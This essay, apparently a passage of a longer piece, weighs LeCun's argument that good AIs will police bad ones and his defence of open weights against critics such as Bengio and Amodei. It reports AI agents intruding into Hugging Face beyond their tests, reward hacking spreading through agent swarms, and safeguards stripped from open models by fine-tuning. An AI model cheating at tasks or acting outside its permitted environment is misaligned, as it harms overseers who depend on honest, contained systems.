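LeCun told TIME that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones "the same way we have police or armies". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, so many people have "insanely powerful weapons" even where the police hold the legal monopoly. When the interviewer asked if that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

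Perrigo, who conducted the interview, reprinted this exchange in a newsletter and called it illuminating. Perrigo was agnostic about existential risk but thought even stupid AIs could be dangerous if people used them badly.

LeCun's answer partly meets the objection, because police don't need to be the only people with weapons as long as they can overpower anyone who misuses one. But they usually arrive after the first shots, which is tolerable only because one gunman can kill a limited number of people. Police also deter crime by threatening punishment, which would have little effect on an attacker who expects to die or a machine that punishment doesn't affect.

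It is also odd that LeCun accepts the comparison. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* reports that in an October 2023 argument on Facebook, he had rejected Bengio's comparison of powerful AI to weapons, saying that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposed LeCun in the Munk Debate, drew the opposite conclusion from American gun violence. He told The Hub that some mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible, and that many of them would give a superintelligent AI that same instruction. Bengio argues similarly in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that violent hatred has done limited damage so far because it is fairly rare and individuals lack the means to act on it at scale. If anyone can get a working recipe for a rogue AI, one or a few genocidal people are enough to do far more damage, so a majority of good actors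 helps only if it stops nearly all of them.

### Bengio's defensive AI under international control

Bengio's FAQ puts the disagreement into a rough formula. Let *P*_A be the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. If that happens, *P*_B is the probability that someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and *P*_C the probability that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned by the way they instruct it. *P*_D is the probability that existing defences then prevent the catastrophe. The risk is about

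*P*_A × [1 − (1 − *P*_B)(1 − *P*_C)] × (1 − *P*_D)

Bengio leaves the values to the reader. With invented values of 0.5 for *P*_A, 0.9 for *P*_B and 0.5 for *P*_C, the risk is 4.8% if defences work 90% of the time and 0.5% if they work 99% of the time. LeCun in effect claims that defences will work almost every time once good actors have improved them with AI. Bengio would also restrict access to the most powerful systems, which would lower *P*_B and *P*_C.

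He doubted the defences of 2023 for two reasons. Societies built their protections against crime to stop humans, and he was not sure they would hold against a stronger intelligence. Cyber defences were designed to stop one piece of malicious code that a person had carefully written, not a vast variety of programs launched together.

Even so, Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, calls for defensive AI as a "Plan B" in case regulation fails. He reasons that people facing an enemy smarter than humans need help that is also smarter than humans. He proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded largely by governments but independent of them. The laboratories would share their progress with one another. If one lost control of an AI, that AI would face "several good AIs of at least equal capability".

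This is very close to LeCun's police. The main difference is that Bengio's laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret, because a rogue AI or a bad actor could read anything they published and design an attack around it. Bengio expected rogue AIs to draw on the latest published research, so unpublished advances would keep the defenders ahead. The rules would also forbid the laboratories from using their AI for military or economic dominance.

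Bengio added that the defenders must themselves be safe, a condition that LeCun's slogan leaves out and that nobody yet knew how to guarantee. LeCun's answer is again guardrails. A weakness of Bengio's plan is that a few laboratories with the world's best AI would hold enormous power. He recognised this and wanted many countries involved, so that if one failed, the others could balance it.

### Buterin's case for choosing defence

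Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares LeCun's enthusiasm for technology and his distrust of central control. But in *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued that people must deliberately favour defensive technology, because pursuing profit will not lead them to it. He called this approach "d/acc", which stands for "defensive acceleration", among other things. His examples include vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, more secure software and hardware, and tools that help people judge what they read online.

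LeCun expects good actors to stay safe by making faster progress in AI generally. Buterin thinks two societies with equally good AI could face very different risks, depending on what else they had built. A good air filter removes a virus whether or not its owner's AI is smarter than the attacker's. In the example of the 1,000 targets, building defenses like this lowers the failure rate, and a lead in AI helps only if someone uses it to build them. Buterin therefore explains how a lead in AI could become protection, which LeCun does not, but he doesn't offer LeCun's assurance that the good side will win anyway.

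### What computer security shows so far

Computer security is the best available test of this claim because both sides already use AI there. One of the clearest cases for LeCun concerns HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, after human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

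Defenders found the flaw first and nobody was using HAWK yet, so the repair cost almost nothing. If they had found the same flaw in a scheme already built into browsers and bank cards, replacing the scheme would have been slow and expensive, and attackers could have exploited the flaw in the meantime.

AI can also write software patches quickly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which autonomous systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. According to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and models have improved a great deal since. But someone still has to test and install each patch, and attackers can study a published patch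 to find the flaw in machines that don't have it yet.

Attackers have used the same models as everyone else. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and the hackers got into a small number of their targets. Anthropic caught them because it could see how they were using its product. It banned their accounts and used Claude to help analyse the evidence. AI helped the defenders, as LeCun predicted, but the attackers did not have a worse model.

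The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents does not fit the picture of good AI against bad AI either. The agents came from one of the best-funded AI companies, which had not set out to attack anyone. LeCun blamed badly built test environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun also said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He may well be right that ordinary precautions would have prevented the intrusion. But those labs make up much of the well-funded majority he is counting on. If they cannot contain their own agents, their money and talent are a poor guide to how well they will defend everyone else.

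### Can AI agents police one another?

LeCun's argument also requires defensive AIs to stay honest among other AIs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

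This counts against the idea that a well-behaved majority will restrain a few bad systems. It also undermines the independence assumption in the 1,000-target example, because one agent's failure made its neighbours more likely to fail.

However, these agents were teammates, and cheating at a task is very different from helping an attacker. LeCun's police could be separate systems with different training and no stake in the task, though they would still have to watch the cheating to catch it. A closer test of his idea would assign some agents only to report cheating, then check whether they keep reporting after seeing other agents get away with it.

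## Open source as the safer course, from Llama 2 onward

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a large language model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and train it further to change its behaviour. Users of a closed model can only send requests through the developer, who can record the requests, refuse them or cut off the user.

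LeCun calls such releases open source, although the standard definition of that term also requires information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the required information.

LeCun wrote on X that interest in the first Llama had convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits of releasing Llama 2 would far outweigh the risks. He now credits Llama 2 with jump-starting the modern AI industry, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

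### Scrutiny, speed and control

LeCun has several independent arguments for openness. The first is about security. In his posts of late 2023, he wrote that open platforms increase safety in AI, just as they do in operating systems and the software behind the internet. When anyone can inspect a program, more people find its flaws and fix them.

This carries over to AI only in part. A programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still test an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. The bigger difference is in fixing flaws. An operating system patch removes the flaw from the machines of users who install it. If someone finds a trick that makes an open model misbehave, the developer can publish a better version, but anyone who wants to use the trick will keep the old one.

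LeCun's second argument is that openness speeds up progress. He credits AI's rapid progress to the open exchange of ideas, code and data. He told TIME that the choice was between hiding the technology in the hope that bad actors never get it and opening it so widely that progress outpaces them.

LeCun's third argument is that a few companies shouldn't control the AI assistants he expects everyone to use. He wants diverse assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs a diverse press. He asked TIME whether a business on the American West Coast could have produced Wikipedia. He thinks people around the world will have to help train these assistants in their own languages and values, and that they will do so only if the platform is open.

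The argument shows that closed AI has a political drawback even if every system works as its makers intended. It doesn't show that open AI is safe, so a reader can accept the argument and still worry about misuse.

LeCun also wants governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone. He opposes rules that apply to any model above a certain size or amount of computing, and has compared them to an export limit on fast computers that Sony's PlayStation 2 exceeded in 2000. Regulating products works well when there is a seller, but it does little about someone who downloads a model to write malware, because that person never puts a product on the market. The last chance to keep an open model from such a person is before its release.

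Meta had a commercial interest in open source. It made its money from advertising, while OpenAI and others sold access to their models, so giving a model away cost Meta little and put pressure on its rivals' prices. LeCun has kept the same view since leaving Meta. But Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, describes LeCun's company, AMI Labs, as open source too, so LeCun still has a commercial stake in open source.

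### Safeguards that a user can remove

On 25 July 2023, days after the release of Llama 2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a US Senate committee the main objection to releasing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." A company that runs its own model, by contrast, can watch how people use it, withdraw a user's access and change what the model will do.

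Removing the safeguards is also cheap. A user with the weights can fine-tune the model again until it complies with harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a leading Chinese open model.

The guardrails in LeCun's own design would hold against a clever prompt, but open release would also make them easy to remove, because anyone with the code could switch them off. This might even be easier than retraining a language model, because the design keeps the guardrails separate from everything else the machine has learned.

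LeCun's reliance on guardrails conflicts with his support for open source. If bad actors can download a capable system and remove its guardrails, protection has to come from good actors with better AI.

### "Let's open source nuclear weapons too"

LeCun's October 2023 argument with Bengio began when LeCun urged the "silent majority" of AI scientists on Facebook to speak up for open platforms and against talk of extinction. Bengio answered that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI safe, and compared open-sourcing it to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that a lot of money was already being spent on making AI reliable, and that designing safe systems was better than imagining catastrophes. According to VentureBeat, Bengio accepted that no policy could reduce the risk to zero but thought restricting access would limit the harm.

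Around the same time, LeCun asked on X whether Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* quotes Hinton's answer: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." Hinton added that the good guys would always have bigger ones, so it should all be fine. LeCun replied that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and said he failed to see the relevance.

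LeCun has a point that AI differs from a bomb, since defenders can use it to find and fix the flaw that an attacker's AI would have exploited. But Hinton's joke was about who owns the technology, and an owner can use a tool for something other than its intended purpose.

The following July, Bengio offered a better comparison in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which asks whether anyone should publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. The sequence is knowledge that would help vaccine makers, yet most readers would want to keep it secret. Bengio wrote that whether sharing knowledge is always good was a painful question for him. He thought open release probably did more good than harm to safety in 2024, because it let academics study the models, which were too weak to be catastrophic. He expected that to change, and wanted elected governments,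 not chief executives, to decide when.

Bengio also responds to LeCun's claim that good AIs will win because there are more good people. He argues that a well-meaning person's AI may still develop harmful instrumental goals, and that good AIs could lose even if they were the majority, because some attacks favour whoever strikes first. His example is a pathogen that someone develops in secret and releases at once, while the defenders still have to look for a cure. Armies have mostly avoided biological weapons because they can infect the side that uses them, but a rogue AI could not be infected.

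Bengio shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power but doubts that open weights would prevent it. He argues that training the most advanced models is becoming so expensive that only a few organisations will be able to do it, and that they will hold great power whether or not they publish the models. He would give outsiders a share in governing those organisations and let trusted researchers examine the code without being able to take a copy.

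### Can a model help someone make a biological weapon?

When TIME raised misuse in January 2024, LeCun cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND had asked small teams to role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. LeCun said this was because models trained on public data can only repeat it, "which means you can get it from Google."

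The study tested written plans, using models from 2023. Later evidence is mixed. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This suggests that o3 could give a novice far more help than a search engine does.

But LeCun had also asked on X whether someone with the instructions could do the hard laboratory work, and the evidence on this point is more favourable to him. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes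 in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The models were also more than a year older than today's.

LeCun's explanation has held up less well than his conclusion, because a model that could only repeat public data would not have found the flaw in the HAWK signature scheme. He made an exception for future systems, and systems that can make discoveries now exist.

Amodei worries about the imbalance between attack and defence. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. This is a prediction, and he wants tests before release to settle the matter.

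### Where would the good actors' lead come from?

An open model reaches everyone on the same day, so good actors can stay ahead of bad ones only if they have some other advantage, such as greater numbers, more computing power, quicker use of the model, or a stronger model that bad actors can't download.

Computing power is a bigger barrier to training a model than to using one. Meta's newest large open model runs on two desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Still, a large company can run thousands of copies to search its own software for flaws, which a small gang cannot afford. It is more doubtful that defenders have an advantage in speed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang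 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Closed models do have a measurable lead over open ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by finding the day a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index. As of 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lead inside the companies that make closed models may be longer.

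The estimated lag is somewhat longer for hacking skills. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry gives the later estimate in the title of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in this area, because a September model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the estimates disagree less than the committees' language suggests.

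AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose closed models gain a dangerous skill, open models match it *L* months later, and a defender needs *R* months to install protection. If *R* is larger than *L*, attackers with open models have *R* − *L* months to strike. With a lag of four months, a browser that updates itself within one month is protected before open models catch up, while a hospital that needs a year is exposed for eight months. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, the hospital would have been exposed for all twelve.

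This is a problem for LeCun's argument. Companies have a lead over bad actors because they keep their best models closed, and the open-source policy he recommends would remove that lead.

His best reply is that a lead helps only the defenders who can use it. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company turned to a Chinese open model to defend itself because the stronger closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions.

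Attackers have benefited too. The House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. One case on each side is too little evidence to show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Closed companies could also answer much of LeCun's objection by giving verified defenders fuller access, which would keep the lead and let more people use it.

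### The disputes of 2026

In June 2026 LeCun attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5. Speaking at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he compared this to banning the printing press. He accepted limits for safety but opposed limits on the spread of knowledge.

The episode supports his argument about power better than any of his hypothetical examples. One government cut off users around the world from a closed product. It could not have cut off people who already had the weights on their own machines. Amodei fears open weights because nobody can take them back, but users abroad can depend on them for the same reason.

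In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price, and officials in Washington considered restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

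Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

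Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argued that the proposals amount to a ban. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, reported a related charge from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that extra scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. A test is not a ban if an open model can pass it, but the same test could be much harder for open models. Users can strip out their safeguards, so a developer may have to show that the model is safe without them.

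Meta, meanwhile, had become more selective. It first offered its Muse Spark models without publishing the weights. In August 2026 it released a small open model, and in October an open version of Muse Spark, under a licence with limited commercial terms. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and checked that it met the company's thresholds for the most severe risks. The release was still open, but it depended on Meta's own judgement that the model met those thresholds, whereas LeCun had wanted to open the technology "as widely as possible".

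Two Republican chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, sponsored the House report, which came out on 20 November. They had investigated why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want an American programme to build open models, which is close to what LeCun would recommend.

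The committees' account of how China caught up is less helpful to LeCun. When DeepSeek became famous in 2025, he said that open source was catching up with closed source, not China with America. The committees attribute much of the Chinese progress to distillation from American closed models. If they are right, open models have advanced quickly partly because of the closed ones, and would not necessarily lead if the closed ones disappeared.

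Two days later LeCun shared a video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and accused him of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", in order to stay in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and likened it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Anthropic profits when customers avoid open models, but that doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, and the July statement contradicts the claim that he wants open models made illegal.

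LeCun traced the habit to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 as too dangerous, when Amodei was a senior researcher there. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) reports that Cornell researchers later had people rate the credibility of its writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so the warning was exaggerated and withholding the larger model had protected people from very little. But GPT-2 could only write passable text, so its record is a poor guide to the risks of models that can break into banks.

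Earlier in November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which shifts attention away from who holds the weights. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the hospital example, resilience would reduce both *R*, the time defenders need, and the damage from any successful attack. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup within a day loses little to ransomware, whether an open or a closed model wrote it.
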